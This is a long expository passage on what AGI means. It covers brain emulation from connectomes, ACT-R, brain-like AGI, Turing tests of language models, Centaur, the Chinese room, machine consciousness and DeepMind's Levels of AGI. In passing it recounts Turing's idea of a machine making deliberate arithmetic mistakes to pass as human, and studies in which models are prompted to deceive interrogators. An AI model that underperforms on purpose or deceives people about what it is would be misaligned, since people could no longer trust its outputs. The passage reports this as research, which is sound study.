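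To simulate an animal's brain, researchers first record the activity of as many neurons as they can while the animal is alive. After its death, they preserve the brain chemically, cut it into slices a few tens of nanometres thick and scan each slice, usually with an electron microscope. Software lines up the images and traces each neuron from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes. The result is a *connectome*, a map of which neurons connect to which. Researchers then write equations for the neurons, adjust them to fit the recordings and run the resulting model on a computer, ideally attached to a simulated body.

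The adult fruit fly is the most complex animal with a complete brain map. The map of the female brain published in 2024 has 139,255 neurons, according to the Chinese news report *科学家利用大脑图谱预测虚拟果蝇运动* (许, 2026). A map of the male central nervous system, published in September 2026, also includes the nerve cord, the fly's counterpart to a spinal cord. It has 166,700 neurons, and reconstructing them took the equivalent of 44 years of human labour in addition to the work done by AI (MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology, *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system*, 2026).

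A map is still a long way from a working brain. As Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, explains, a connectome gives the number of synapses (the junctions between neurons) but not their exact strength or delay, nor the electrical properties of each cell. Most fly simulations therefore use a very simple neuron, which adds up its inputs until they reach a threshold and then fires. In a 2024 model by Philip Shiu and colleagues, every neuron had identical settings, and the wiring map supplied the rest:

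strength of the connection from neuron j to neuron i = c × A(i, j)

Here A(i, j) is the number of synapses from j to i, with a minus sign if they inhibit firing, and c is a single constant for the entire brain, which the researchers found by trial and error. If one neuron has 20 excitatory synapses onto a second, each of its spikes moves the second 20c closer to firing. Each spike from a third neuron with 5 inhibitory synapses onto the second would move it 5c further from firing. The model is crude, but when the team activated the neurons that sense sugar, activity spread to neurons involved in feeding.

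A newer model adds a body. 许 reports that researchers from the Janelia Research Campus in Virginia presented a digital fly at a neuroscience conference in November 2026. They had connected each of 96 leg muscles to the neurons that contract it, and thousands of bristles and other sensors to the neurons that carry their signals. When they prompted the digital fly to walk left or right, a group of neurons running from the brain to the nerve cord behaved much as they do in living flies. Switching on the same neurons made the digital fly turn.

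The maps and models are much less complete for larger animals. The table combines the status Zanichelli and colleagues reported in 2025 with the fly results from 2026.

| Animal | Neurons | Wiring map | Working models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | About 300 | About ten complete maps | Basic behaviours in a simulated body |
| Fruit fly | About 140,000 in the brain | Complete for both sexes | Whole-brain models that predict some circuits for feeding and grooming; walking in a simulated body |
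| Mouse | About 70 million | A cubic millimetre of visual cortex, with about 120,000 neurons | Detailed patches of cortex with partly inferred wiring |
| Human | About 86 billion | About a cubic millimetre of cortex, less than a millionth of the brain | Tests of human-scale networks with simplified neurons |

The entry for humans is easy to misread as a copy of a real brain. A supercomputer can run a network with roughly as many units as a human brain, but nobody knows how to connect the units the way any actual person's neurons are connected. Such a run is mainly a test of the computer and provides very little information about the brain.

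Even the nematode worm's brain has proved hard to simulate. Scientists published its wiring in 1986, and any laptop could run a simple model of its 300 neurons. Yet Asterisk's *We Can, Must, and Will Simulate Nematode Brains* counts more than 25 years of attempts with little success, though it argues that today's technology finally makes the task possible. Researchers still don't know what each connection does. Zanichelli and colleagues report that nobody has recorded more than 90% of any animal's neurons at once. The best figure for the worm is about half. Researchers also seldom have a recording and a wiring map from the same individual, and most models leave out the chemicals that change how whole groups of neurons behave.

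Lifelike movement can hide these gaps. After the male fly map came out, people posted videos of "fly brains" playing the games *Beat Saber* and *Doom*. Mineault looked at the demonstrations whose code he could find and concluded that nobody had uploaded a fly. The *Beat Saber* player, for instance, was trained on a single track, made little use of its visual input and couldn't play other tracks.

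In *The digital sphinx*, Tuthill and three colleagues (2026) made the same point with a deliberately absurd experiment. They fed the sensations of a simulated fly's body into the connectome of a worm, which has no legs, and trained an artificial neural network to turn the worm's motor signals into leg movements. The simulated fly walked very much like a real one. Since a worm's wiring cannot explain how flies walk, the trained network must have supplied what the connectome lacked. The Janelia model is more convincing than a video of a walking fly because its internal activity also resembles recordings from real flies, though only for some neurons and movements.

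Cost is a further obstacle for mammals. Reconstructing one neuron cost about $16,500 for the original worm map and about $100 in recent work on zebrafish larvae. At $100 per neuron, reconstructing a mouse brain would cost about $7 billion and a human brain about $8.6 trillion. Schons's *Building Brains on a Computer* cites a 2023 estimate by the Wellcome Trust, a research charity, of $200–300 million for imaging a mouse brain and $7–21 billion for proofreading by people. Better AI tracing should considerably reduce the proofreading cost. It will not help with recording brain activity, since no known method can follow every neuron in a living mammal's brain.

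### Copying the steps of thought

Psychologists can use a *cognitive architecture* to model thinking without modelling neurons. It is a fixed set of memory, learning and decision mechanisms meant to support all of a mind's tasks. Allen Newell, whose General Problem Solver had failed to become a general theory of the mind, later championed the idea and built an architecture called Soar. He thought psychologists were studying memory, vision and language too separately, because a single mind does all of these things.

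Wang worries that separately built functions won't combine. In *What Is Artificial Intelligence?*, Rapaport similarly answers that separate modules might work together if a central system coordinates them. ACT-R, an architecture that John Anderson and others developed at Carnegie Mellon University, has this design.

Anderson, Bothell and colleagues, in *An Integrated Theory of the Mind*, describe modules for seeing, moving the hands, remembering facts and keeping track of goals. Each module has a buffer that holds one item at a time, such as the object a person is looking at or the fact they have just recalled. The central system can read only the buffers. It follows rules of the form "if the buffers contain this, do that", applying one rule per cycle of about 50 milliseconds.

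One experiment gave people two easy jobs. They had to press a key to show whether a mark on a screen was on the left, in the middle or on the right, and to say aloud whether a tone was low, middling or high. When people did the jobs separately, they took 279 milliseconds on average for the mark and 445 for the tone. They then did both at once, with the mark and the tone starting together. ACT-R's account of the combined task goes as follows:

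1. The visual module detects the mark's position in 50 milliseconds. The hearing module has started on the tone, which takes longer.
2. The central system applies a rule that requests the right key press. This takes another 50 milliseconds.
3. The hand module prepares and makes the movement.
4. Meanwhile, the hearing module finishes identifying the tone, and the central system, now free, applies a rule that requests the spoken answer.
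5. The speech module prepares and produces the word.

The central system can do only one thing at a time, but the two jobs need it at different moments. The model therefore predicts only a very slight delay, because small variations in timing occasionally make one job wait for the other. People took 283 and 456 milliseconds, increases of 4 and 11 milliseconds. The model also predicts that if the experimenters started the mark slightly later, so that both jobs needed a rule at the same instant, one response would be delayed by up to 50 milliseconds.

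Memory gives modellers more to check. In ACT-R, every stored fact has a level of activation, A, which rises with frequent and recent use and with cues from the current situation. The time needed to recall the fact is

recall time = F × e^(−A)

where F is a constant that the modellers fit to data. If a fact's activation falls by 0.2, recall takes about 22% longer.

The *ACT-R Tutorial* (2005) applies this to an experiment in which people memorise sentences that put a person in a place, then judge whether a test sentence was one of them. A person who appears in several sentences is a weaker cue to each, so recall should be slower. For a place that appears in one sentence, the model takes 1.084 seconds if the person also appears in one, 1.142 seconds if the person appears in two and 1.190 seconds if in three. Across all conditions, the model's times correlate with people's at 0.864 and differ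 from them by 0.049 seconds on average. The model reproduces the pattern but only roughly matches the size of the effects, since the average difference is nearly half the 0.106-second slowdown from one sentence to three.

A model's errors can also be compared with people's. An ACT-R model that repeats back a list sometimes retrieves an item that only partly matches the one it needs, so it may swap two neighbouring items or confuse letters that sound alike, such as B and V. Longer lists divide the activation among more items and leave more time for it to decay, so the model takes longer and makes more mistakes, as people do.

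ACT-R therefore resembles people mainly in the process it follows. Anderson and colleagues also claim that its parts correspond to the functions of particular brain regions, for example that its rules correspond to the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain. The model contains no simulated neurons.

ACT-R is meant to be broad, with the same modules serving every task, but its working models are narrow. Wang's survey of AGI projects explains that researchers write a program in ACT-R for each new task and add assumptions about that task. This gives them some freedom to make the results fit. It also means the model of the tone experiment can't recall a list, even though it has the same modules as the model that can. The bundle of a thousand narrow programs had a similar limit, although ACT-R's programs share one theory of how a mind works.

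### Copying how the brain learns

A third approach copies the way brains learn, but not the wiring of any particular brain or the detailed steps of particular tasks. AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes calls the result "brain-like AGI" and, in *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety*, describes it as an algorithm that uses principles of learning and cognition similar to the brain's. Engineers would probably develop it by working out what the important parts of the brain compute, but they would not have to scan anyone's brain.

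Byrnes divides the brain roughly into two parts. The cortex and some other regions run large-scale learning algorithms and contain very little knowledge at birth. The hypothalamus and brainstem contain specific, evolved reflexes and drives. When a toddler touches a hot stove, a reflex pulls the hand away and pain marks the event as bad. Genes make burns painful but contain no information about stoves, so the child's cortex has to learn to expect pain from stoves. Next time, the child can plan a route through the kitchen that avoids the stove.

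The AI version would have the same three ingredients, which *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”* treats as central to the problem. It would have a *reward function*, which is code that plays the part of pain and pleasure. It would use *model-based reinforcement learning*, which means learning how the world works and using that knowledge to plan for reward. And it would learn continually, instead of finishing its training before anyone used it.

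Brain-like AGI would have nobody's memories and would have to learn accountancy, while an emulation of an accountant's brain would already have the accountant's memories and habits. Human drives include an interest in other people's company and approval. If a developer left such drives out of the reward function, the machine would learn much as a person does but pursue quite different ends. Byrnes therefore regards making such a system safe as an unsolved technical problem that centres on the design of the reward function.

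Breadth is more plausible here than in the other two approaches, because human learning algorithms already work for farming, chess and law. But nobody has built brain-like AGI, and the definition is loose. AlphaZero had several of the listed ingredients: a reward for winning, a network that learned and a way of planning ahead. But its programmers gave it the rules of each game, and it stopped learning when training ended. Whether it is slightly brain-like or not brain-like at all depends on which ingredients are essential, and neuroscientists don't yet know enough about the cortex to say.

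### A copied mouse and a loosely brain-like network

An emulation has the same breadth of abilities as the brain it copies. A faithful emulation of a mouse brain, given a good simulated body, could explore a maze, remember where the food was, and learn that a certain sound meant danger. It could do a much wider variety of things than Deep Blue, but it still couldn't read a sentence or add up a bill, and running it a thousand times faster wouldn't change that.

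A machine that copies a mouse brain also doesn't fit well among human-like machines. It resembles people only in the ways that all mammals' brains do, so copying a brain doesn't make it a system that imitates the human mind.

Even an emulated human brain might not have broad abilities at first. A copy of a newborn's brain would have human structure but almost no skills, and it would need a body and years of experience to acquire them. Under Wang and Goertzel's definition, which is based on the potential to learn, it could count as general from the start if its connections could change as a child's do. A copy of an adult's brain with fixed connections could do whatever the adult knew how to do, but it would be unable to learn a new trade.

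Artificial neural networks are less like the brain than their name suggests. A typical unit multiplies each of its inputs by a number, adds the results and applies a simple formula to the total. On the scale that Zanichelli and colleagues use to rate brain models, a standard network ranks lowest for variety of cells, because it has only one type, and for timing, because it does not model time. Wang excludes such networks from his structure category because it covers only projects whose designs are judged by their similarity to the brain, whereas most engineers treat the brain as a source of ideas.

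Some artificial networks meet that standard. In 2024, according to 许, Janelia researchers and a team at the University of Tübingen built one from the wiring of the fly's visual system, with units that corresponded to real neurons. After they trained it to detect moving objects in videos, its activity matched recordings from flies watching movement. The worm connectome in the digital sphinx also came from a real animal, but its activity while "walking" did not correspond to anything a worm or a fly does.

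The units of a large language model don't represent particular neurons, so nobody could check them against recordings in this way. If such a model is human-like, the resemblance must be of another kind, and the obvious place to look is the text it produces.

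## Machines that behave like people, and whether they have minds

The idea of judging a machine by its text alone predates machines that could write well. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) thought the question "Can machines think?" too meaningless to discuss and proposed a game in its place.

### The imitation game

Three people play the original version of Turing's imitation game. A man and a woman sit out of sight while an interrogator sends them typed questions. The man pretends to be the woman, the woman tries to help the interrogator, and the interrogator has to decide which is which. Turing asked whether the interrogator would go wrong as often if a machine took the man's place. In most later versions, a person and a machine both try to convince the interrogator that they are human.

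Typing hides the players' looks and voices but leaves the interrogator free to raise almost any subject. Turing's sample questions include a request for a sonnet, a chess problem and a sum, 34,957 plus 70,764. After about 30 seconds, the imagined player answers 105,621, which is 100 too low. Turing later explains that a machine playing the game would hide its skill at arithmetic by making deliberate mistakes, because perfect accuracy would give it away.

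Turing proposed testing whether a machine could fool an interrogator as often as the man does in the original imitation game. He also predicted that in about fifty years, an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of making the right choice after five minutes. People often mistake the 70% in this forecast for the pass mark.

### How often people mistake AI for a person

Jones and Bergen (2026) ran the best-known modern version of the Turing test, reported in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*. Their first results circulated in 2025. They recruited 126 undergraduates in San Diego and 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. In each game, an interrogator chatted on a split screen with a person and an AI system at the same time, for up to five minutes, and then chose the one that seemed human. They analysed 1,023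 games.

Some of the language models received an instruction to convince the interrogator that they were human, along with background information such as recent news. Others also received the persona of an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. The researchers included ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s that follows simple hand-written rules, to check that interrogators could spot a weak imitation. They later ran a 15-minute version with 205 new participants. By then OpenAI had retired GPT-4.5, so they used GPT-5.

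The table gives the share of games in which the interrogator picked the AI system as the human. At 50%, interrogators do no better than guessing.

| System | Persona | 5 minutes | 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | Yes | 73% | Not tested |
| GPT-4.5 | No | 36% | Not tested |
| GPT-5 | Yes | Not tested | 59% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Yes | 56% | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | No | 38% | Not tested |
| GPT-4o | No | 21% | Not tested |
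| ELIZA | None | 23% | 17% |

The persona doubled the share of interrogators who took GPT-4.5 for a human. The results also depended on who the interrogators were. Llama with the persona fooled 65% of the Prolific workers but only 45% of the undergraduates, who could ask about the latest slang or where to get lunch on campus.

The two lowest scores in the five-minute games best show the difference between human likeness and breadth of ability. Interrogators took GPT-4o and ELIZA for human about equally often, although GPT-4o could write computer programs and explain chemistry, while ELIZA could do almost nothing except keep a conversation going. A high score is no better as a sign of breadth, because interrogators rarely tested for it. They made small talk in 61% of games and asked about knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. Some interrogators chose ELIZA because it seemed sarcastic or rude,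 which they didn't expect from AI. Verdicts that identified the human because he or she did not know something were among the most accurate.

According to Jones and Bergen, a machine can beat real people at seeming human because interrogators compare each player with their own idea of what people and machines are like, and some people fit that idea badly. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen says the test is increasingly "measuring humanlikeness". *RogueAI*, a 2026 conference paper, observes that models routinely pass casual versions of the test, but that few researchers regard this as evidence of intelligence in any robust sense, because fluent text is no longer a sign of thought.

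### Harder versions of the test

Critics have said that the judges had too little time and too little reason to try. Temtsin (*A Rigorous Turing Test*, 2025) set no time limit, and only one participant mistook the GPT-4-generation language model for the human. Rahimov, Zamler and Azaria (*The Turing Test is More Relevant Than Ever*, 2025) objected that the San Diego participants switched between interrogating and answering, earned nothing extra for being right, and failed to catch even ELIZA in about a quarter of games. In their stricter test, each person had one role and had to pass a quiz on the instructions, and both humans earned a bonus if the interrogator identified the AI. A model that had passed in a two-minute chat with no human for comparison failed this test.

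The 15-minute games largely answer the complaint about time, at least for newer models. Nobody has answered the complaint about incentives as fully, and Jones and Bergen themselves suggest trying payment for accuracy, practice with feedback and expert interrogators.

A later test in Finland gave the judges even more time, with games lasting 30 to 100 minutes. Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, expected ChatGPT 5.2 to fail the test and registered that prediction in advance. Models have seen far less Finnish than English, and everyday spoken Finnish differs markedly from the written language. Each of the 36 judges questioned a person and the model. In their final verdicts, 17 were right, 16 wrong and 3 undecided, which is no better than chance.

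Judges who relied on language, especially on slang as a sign of a human, were wrong more often than right. Those who asked about memories, tastes and feelings, or who probed for the known weaknesses of language models, did somewhat better. The Finnish judges might improve if they learned which cues to ignore. Segersven also took part in an earlier test among rock climbers, in which a model got the slang and the facts right but couldn't convincingly describe fear or the discipline of training.

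Bergen told UC San Diego that models could appear human-like but perhaps could not work out what that would take. In the Finnish experiment, a model wrote the instructions for appearing human, though people still had to ask for them. Instead of writing a persona themselves, Segersven and Henttonen gave ChatGPT 5.2 the description of the experiment that the human players received, asked it to write instructions for an imitator, and used what it wrote.

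Imitating a particular person in front of that person's friends is harder. In *Who are you?*, Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026) built a system from ten years of one researcher's personal messages. Interrogators chose the system over friends pretending to be the researcher in 7 of 10 rounds, and chose the real researcher over the system in 13 of 20. With so few rounds, neither result is distinguishable from guessing. The rules also kept the conversation to set topics, such as how to rescue a baby elephant from a skyscraper, and discouraged questions about shared memories.

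### Centaur and the prediction of human choices

A conversation is a loose way to compare a machine with people because so much depends on the judge. Psychology experiments allow a tighter comparison because they record exactly what each participant chose. Marcel Binz and colleagues used such records to make Centaur, a model they presented in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (*Nature*, 2025). They wanted one model for the whole range of human behaviour, and they objected that existing theories each cover only one part of it. Prospect theory, for example, describes how people choose between risky options but not how they learn or plan.

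Binz and colleagues built Centaur by further training a version of Llama 3.1 on written transcripts of 160 experiments, with more than 60,000 participants and more than 10 million choices. A transcript might describe two slot machines, then list which one a participant played each time and what it paid. Centaur predicts the participant's next choice.

The researchers scored each prediction by the probability that Centaur had given to what the person actually did:

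score = −ln(probability given to the actual choice)

Lower scores are better. If the participant plays the left-hand machine and Centaur gave that choice a probability of 0.8, the score is 0.22. Giving each machine a probability of 0.5 would score 0.69. On participants whose records it had not seen, Centaur did better than the untuned Llama and, in almost every experiment, better than models that psychologists had designed for that kind of task.

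The harder test used experiments that were not in the training data. One kept the structure of a training experiment but changed the story, replacing spaceships with magic carpets. Another offered three options where the training version had two. A third involved logical reasoning, which the training experiments had not covered. Centaur again predicted people's choices better than the untuned model.

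Other researchers have found gaps between predicting people and behaving like them. A model that predicts a participant's next choice sees what the person really did on every earlier turn, so its mistakes don't build up as they can when it simulates a participant and continues from its own choices. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025) compares these two uses on tasks including the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, in which people sort cards by colour, shape or number without being told the rule, learn only whether each attempt was right, and have to notice when the rule changes. Centaur, which had not trained on this task, predicted people's choices less well than a model built for the purpose. When it did the sorting itself, it was less accurate than people. It kept using old rules for too long and also abandoned rules that still worked.

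Jeffrey Bowers, a psychologist at the University of Bristol, and his colleagues looked for abilities in Centaur that no human has. They gave it a short-term memory test in which people can usually repeat about seven digits. Centaur repeated as many as 256. Unlike ACT-R, Centaur has no memory limit of this kind built into its design, so it has to learn one from examples.

Even a perfect match between a machine's behavior and a person's would still leave open how the machine produced it. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) argues that a system that thinks and one that doesn't could score the same if researchers compare only their outputs. Similarly, a tide table compiled from old records of high water can predict next week's tides accurately without modeling the moon or gravity.

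Centaur's breadth is also disputed. *Zenons Demon and the Denial of Domain-Generality* (2026) argues that Centaur has only ever had one task, finishing a story about somebody in an experiment, and that only the stories change. That is a good reason not to call Centaur a unified theory of the mind, but it doesn't show that Centaur is narrow. Everything a language model does, including writing computer programs, could be described as finishing a text, so the same argument would make every language model narrow.

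### The Chinese room

Searle's argument against what he called strong AI starts by assuming that the machine performs perfectly. He imagines himself locked in a room with boxes of Chinese symbols and an English rulebook for handling them. He knows no Chinese. People outside pass in strings of symbols, and he follows the rules to choose which strings to pass back. He doesn't know that he is receiving questions and returning answers as good as a native speaker's. Searle understands none of the exchange, although he does everything a computer would do if the rulebook were its program.

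In later writings he set the argument out in steps:

1. A program is purely formal. It specifies which symbols to write down and when, and it identifies them only by their shape.
2. A mind has contents. When a Chinese speaker reads the word for rice, the word is about rice.
3. Following rules for handling symbols is not enough to give them meaning.
4. Therefore running a program is not enough to give anything a mind.

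Most of the dispute concerns the third step, which the story of the room is meant to support. Searle accepted that machines can think, because he regarded the brain as a biological machine whose cells and chemistry cause thought. But he believed that a computer simulation of a brain would not understand anything, just as a simulated storm would not make anyone wet.

According to the *systems reply*, Searle is only one component, like the processor in a computer, and the whole arrangement of man, rulebook and boxes might understand Chinese even if he doesn't, just as a person understands English although no single neuron does. Searle answered that he could memorise the rulebook and work in an open field. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. Defenders of the reply respond that his head would then contain two systems, one that speaks English and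 one that speaks Chinese, and that asking the English speaker reveals nothing about the other.

The systems reply shows a gap in the argument, since a whole often has properties that its parts lack. But it gives no reason to believe the whole understands. People who find it absurd that a man and a rulebook could together understand Chinese tend to side with Searle. Others point out that the rulebook would have to be unimaginably large and intricate, so intuitions about ordinary books may be a poor guide to it.

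Supporters of the *robot reply* accept that a program shut in a room has only symbols, and propose connecting those symbols to the world. If the computer controls a robot with cameras and hands, its symbol for rice can depend on seeing, picking up and cooking rice. Searle replied that the camera's signals would reach him as more symbols, and that he could send out the symbols that move the robot's arm without knowing there was one. He also noted that supporters of the reply had given up part of the thesis he was attacking by requiring something besides the right program. They may accept this and still argue that meaning comes from the link between symbol and thing, which can exist without the man inside being aware of it.

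### Did Watson know that it had won?

Searle applied the argument to Watson in a 2011 *Wall Street Journal* article, whose headline said that Watson didn't know it had won on *Jeopardy!* The blog post *Just FYI* quotes the article at length. Searle wrote that IBM had invented an ingenious program, but that "symbols are not meanings" and Watson had no way to get from one to the other.

Watson registered the score in a limited sense, because it used the state of the game to decide when to buzz and how much to bet. But it could not have answered a question about its victory, because it treated every input as a clue and its library contained nothing about the match. A person who rejects the Chinese room argument entirely can therefore still agree with Searle's headline that Watson didn't know it had won.

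Boris Katz, who worked on question answering at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, reached a similar conclusion for a different reason. In MIT Technology Review's *The Brains Behind Watson* (2011), he says Watson's occasional blunders show that it was not capable of anything like human cognition. His example is "Toronto", Watson's answer to a clue in the category "U.S. Cities". Better engineering could weaken Katz's argument by removing the blunders, but not Searle's, which already assumes flawless answers.

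Turing had encountered an early form of Searle's complaint. In 1949 the surgeon Geoffrey Jefferson said that no machine would equal a brain until it could write a sonnet because of emotions it felt, and know that it had written it. Turing suggested questioning the machine as an examiner questions a student suspected of learning by rote. In his example, the examiner asks whether "a spring day" would do as well as "a summer's day", and the machine answers that it wouldn't scan. Watson would have failed such an interview, but current language models can handle it. Turing and Searle could therefore have agreed about Watson, but their views lead to different conclusions about current language models.

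### Imitation, understanding and consciousness

Searle's Chinese room shows why whether a machine can imitate a person, whether it understands and whether it is conscious are separate questions. In the room, Searle gives answers that pass for those of a Chinese speaker. He does not understand the conversation, even though he is fully conscious.

Other combinations are also easy to find. A Finn who knows no English would fail the San Diego test despite being conscious and understanding a great deal. A newborn can probably feel pain but doesn't understand sentences. Whether a system could understand without being conscious is disputed. Searle thought that genuine understanding depends on consciousness. Someone who defines understanding as an ability, such as being able to explain a contract, apply it to a new case and notice a contradiction in it, can say that a machine understands without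 deciding whether it feels anything.

The three claims also call for different evidence. We can test imitation by counting judges' verdicts, and understanding, in the sense of an ability, by setting new problems and checking whether the answers are consistent. There is no agreed test for consciousness. Turing argued that if we demand to be the machine before we accept that it thinks, we should demand the same of other people. In practice, we follow the "polite convention that everyone thinks". He admitted that there was something mysterious about consciousness, but did not think the mystery had to be solved to answer his question about the game.

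The convention is easier to defend for people than for language models. Other people have brains like ours and learned to say "that hurts" when something hurt them. A language model has learned from a huge number of sentences in which people describe their feelings, so it would produce such sentences whether or not it felt anything. Jones and Bergen found that questions about human experiences were among the least effective ways to identify the AI, and suggest the same explanation. *Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans* (Dolan, 2026) reports their caution that passing the test does not show that a machine is conscious.

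### Minds in definitions of AGI

At least one early definition of AGI includes a mental life. In *Contemporary Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence*, the opening chapter of the book that spread the term, Pennachin and Goertzel describe the aim as a program that can solve a variety of complex problems in different domains and controls itself, "with its own thoughts, worries, feelings, strengths, weaknesses and predispositions".

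Taken literally, this would mean that no list of completed tasks could establish that AGI had arrived, because a machine might do every job in the economy without ever worrying. On a looser reading, a "worry" is any internal state that keeps directing the system's attention to a possible problem. Engineers could build such a state and check for it, but its presence would not imply that the system felt anxious.

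The rest of the chapter favours the looser reading. Pennachin and Goertzel list what an AGI system should be able to do: solve problems without restriction to one domain, handle some domains especially efficiently, combine general and specialised skills, learn from its surroundings and from teachers, and get better at new kinds of problem with experience. The list does not include feelings, and they concede that even so it may be too anthropomorphic. They also call passing the Turing test sufficient for AGI but not necessary. They think it is unreasonable to expect a program without a body to talk convincingly about having flu. Language models have since become good at that kind of talk. The San Diego results cast more doubt on whether passing the test is sufficient for AGI than on whether it is necessary, because interrogators seldom asked for anything difficult.

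By 2012, Goertzel was leaving mental states out of his account of AGI. Wang and Goertzel describe the intelligence in AGI as a "general-purpose capability" that extends to fundamentally new areas. Gubrud had already specified in his 1997 definition that the machines need not be conscious, and Legg and Hutter's formula counts only rewards. Most current definitions are likewise based on capabilities, so someone who says that AGI has arrived is usually not claiming that a machine is conscious.

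### AI that seems conscious

Machine consciousness has become a practical question for reasons that have little to do with AGI. Many people talk to chatbots every day, and some become convinced that the chatbots are conscious. In August 2025 Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, published an essay about what he called "seemingly conscious AI". He saw no evidence that existing systems were conscious, but he worried that companies could soon build ones that convincingly seemed to be, with memory, a stable personality and claims about their own experience. He feared that people would then campaign for machine rights, and he wanted developers to avoid making systems that seem conscious.

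Anthropic has been more willing to treat the question as open. In the same month, it gave some of its Claude models the ability to end persistently abusive conversations, partly as a precaution in case the models' welfare matters, which it said was highly uncertain. The two positions are partly compatible, since a company could stop its chatbot from claiming feelings and still take modest precautions in case it had some. They differ over whether it would be worse to care for machines that feel nothing or to ignore machines that suffer.

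Some researchers look at how a system works rather than how it appears. In 2023 Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and 17 colleagues drew up a list of indicators from scientific theories of consciousness. One theory holds that a mental content becomes conscious when the brain makes it available to many specialised processes at once through a shared "workspace" of limited capacity, so the researchers ask whether an AI system has a similar workspace. They concluded that no system at the time was a strong candidate for consciousness, but saw no obvious technical barrier to building one that met the indicators. Their working assumption was that the right computations are enough for consciousness. Searle denied this, so a system could meet every indicator without giving him a reason to change his mind.

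## Whether general intelligence has to resemble human intelligence

Most current definitions of AGI leave consciousness out. People who accept this may still expect a general machine to be human-like in other ways, such as thinking in the same steps or learning as a child does. The opposing view is that the range of tasks a system can handle is independent of how closely it resembles a person.

If that is right, all four combinations should be possible.

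| | Unlike humans | Human-like |
|---|---|---|
| **Narrow** | Stockfish, a chess program; AlphaFold | An ACT-R model of one experiment; the Structure-Mapping Engine, a model of analogy |
| **General** | A large language model, in how it works | A working emulation of an adult's brain, which nobody has built |

Stockfish plays only chess, and it plays better than any human by examining far more positions than a person could. The Structure-Mapping Engine matches the relations in two situations, such as planets circling the sun and electrons circling a nucleus. Psychologists use it to model how people find analogies. *Structural Ranking of the Cognitive Plausibility of Computational Models of Analogy* (2026) rates the engine and several other systems on a checklist with separate entries for generality and for how closely a model's performance matches people's. Listing them separately implies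 that neither property follows from the other.

Language models are the most disputable example. They write enough like people to fool many judges, so "unlike humans" has to refer to how they work. Musser writes that language is a distinct faculty in humans, since people with brain damage can lose the ability to speak or understand words and still do mathematics, play chess and compose music. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, told him that language models don't separate language from reasoning so cleanly. Agüera y Arcas thinks predicting text requires so much knowledge of the world that a model that masters it gains a much broader capacity.

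### The argument and two objections

The case for independence has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A system's generality depends on which tasks it can do, or learn to do, and how well.
2. Its human likeness depends on other things, such as its structure, the steps of its thinking or whether it has a mind.
3. There is usually more than one way to do a task.
4. Therefore a system can do what people do without working as they do, and a system that works as people do may be able to do very little.

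The first premise is a choice of definition. Anyone who thinks "general intelligence" means a mind like ours will reject it, and no experiment can prove them wrong. The third premise is easy to support for single tasks, since Kasparov and Deep Blue both played excellent chess by very different methods. It is less certain that everything people do can be done in more than one way.

The second premise needs a qualification because some kinds of likeness to humans imply breadth. A machine that behaved exactly like a competent adult in every situation would have an adult's range of abilities, and so would a faithful emulation of that adult. Conversely, a machine that could do everything people do would share part of their ability profile, since it would have all their skills. It still wouldn't need a brain-like structure or a mental life.

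Even if human beings are the only clear case of general intelligence, a single example can't establish that general intelligence has to resemble theirs. People also sleep and forget things, and we can't tell from their example alone which of these features general intelligence needs. Morris and colleagues answer the objection that the human way may be the only way by citing modern language models, which succeed without human-like learning.

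The objector can reply that language models lack the kind of generality that matters. Joscha Bach of the California Institute for Machine Consciousness told Musser that a truly intelligent system should not need to read the entire internet, and that it would read far less than a person yet learn and reason much better. If general intelligence means efficient learning, as Chollet proposes, human beings may still be the best example of it. That gives engineers a good reason to study how people learn, but it doesn't justify requiring human-like learning, because a machine that learned just as efficiently by a very different method would also meet Chollet's definition.

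The other objection is that any test of breadth needs tasks, and testers choose human ones, such as reading a contract or comforting a friend, so generality seems to be just another name for likeness to humans. But a system can do human tasks without using human methods, so a higher score doesn't necessarily mean that it works more like a human.

Testing machines on human tasks introduces a bias, because a machine gets no credit for abilities that people lack. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of perceiving the world through lidar, which measures distances with laser light. A human-based test can show that a machine covers the human range of abilities, but it may underestimate the breadth of a machine with abilities outside that range. Legg and Hutter's universal measure avoids this bias, but nobody can calculate it.

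### Levels of AGI

Google DeepMind's *Levels of AGI* scheme separates breadth from human likeness. Morris and colleagues compared nine accounts of AGI and drew six principles from them, the first of which is to judge a system by its capabilities rather than its processes. Under this principle, an AGI doesn't have to think or understand as people do, be conscious, or have feelings. Part of the reason is practical, because a machine's performance is much easier to observe than its consciousness. Morris and colleagues add that research into the inner workings of AI models may one day make measures of process useful.

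The other five principles are as follows:

- A definition should cover both generality and performance.
- The tasks should be mental, not physical, but should include "metacognitive" ones such as learning a new skill or knowing when to ask for help.
- A system qualifies by what it can do, whether or not anybody has put it to work.
- Tests should use tasks that people value in real life, even if these are harder to score.
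- There should be a series of levels instead of one finishing line.

The scheme is a grid. The columns separate narrow systems, which handle a clearly limited task or set of tasks, from general ones, which handle a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. The rows give the level of performance. Its examples date from September 2023.

| Level | Performance | Narrow systems | General systems |
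|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | Not applicable | Calculator software | Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do the work |
| 1: Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | SHRDLU, an early rule-based program | ChatGPT, Llama 2 |
| 2: Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Watson | None |
| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, the image generator DALL-E 2 | None |
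| 4: Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None |
| 5: Superhuman | Better than every human | AlphaFold, AlphaZero, Stockfish | None; this would be artificial superintelligence |

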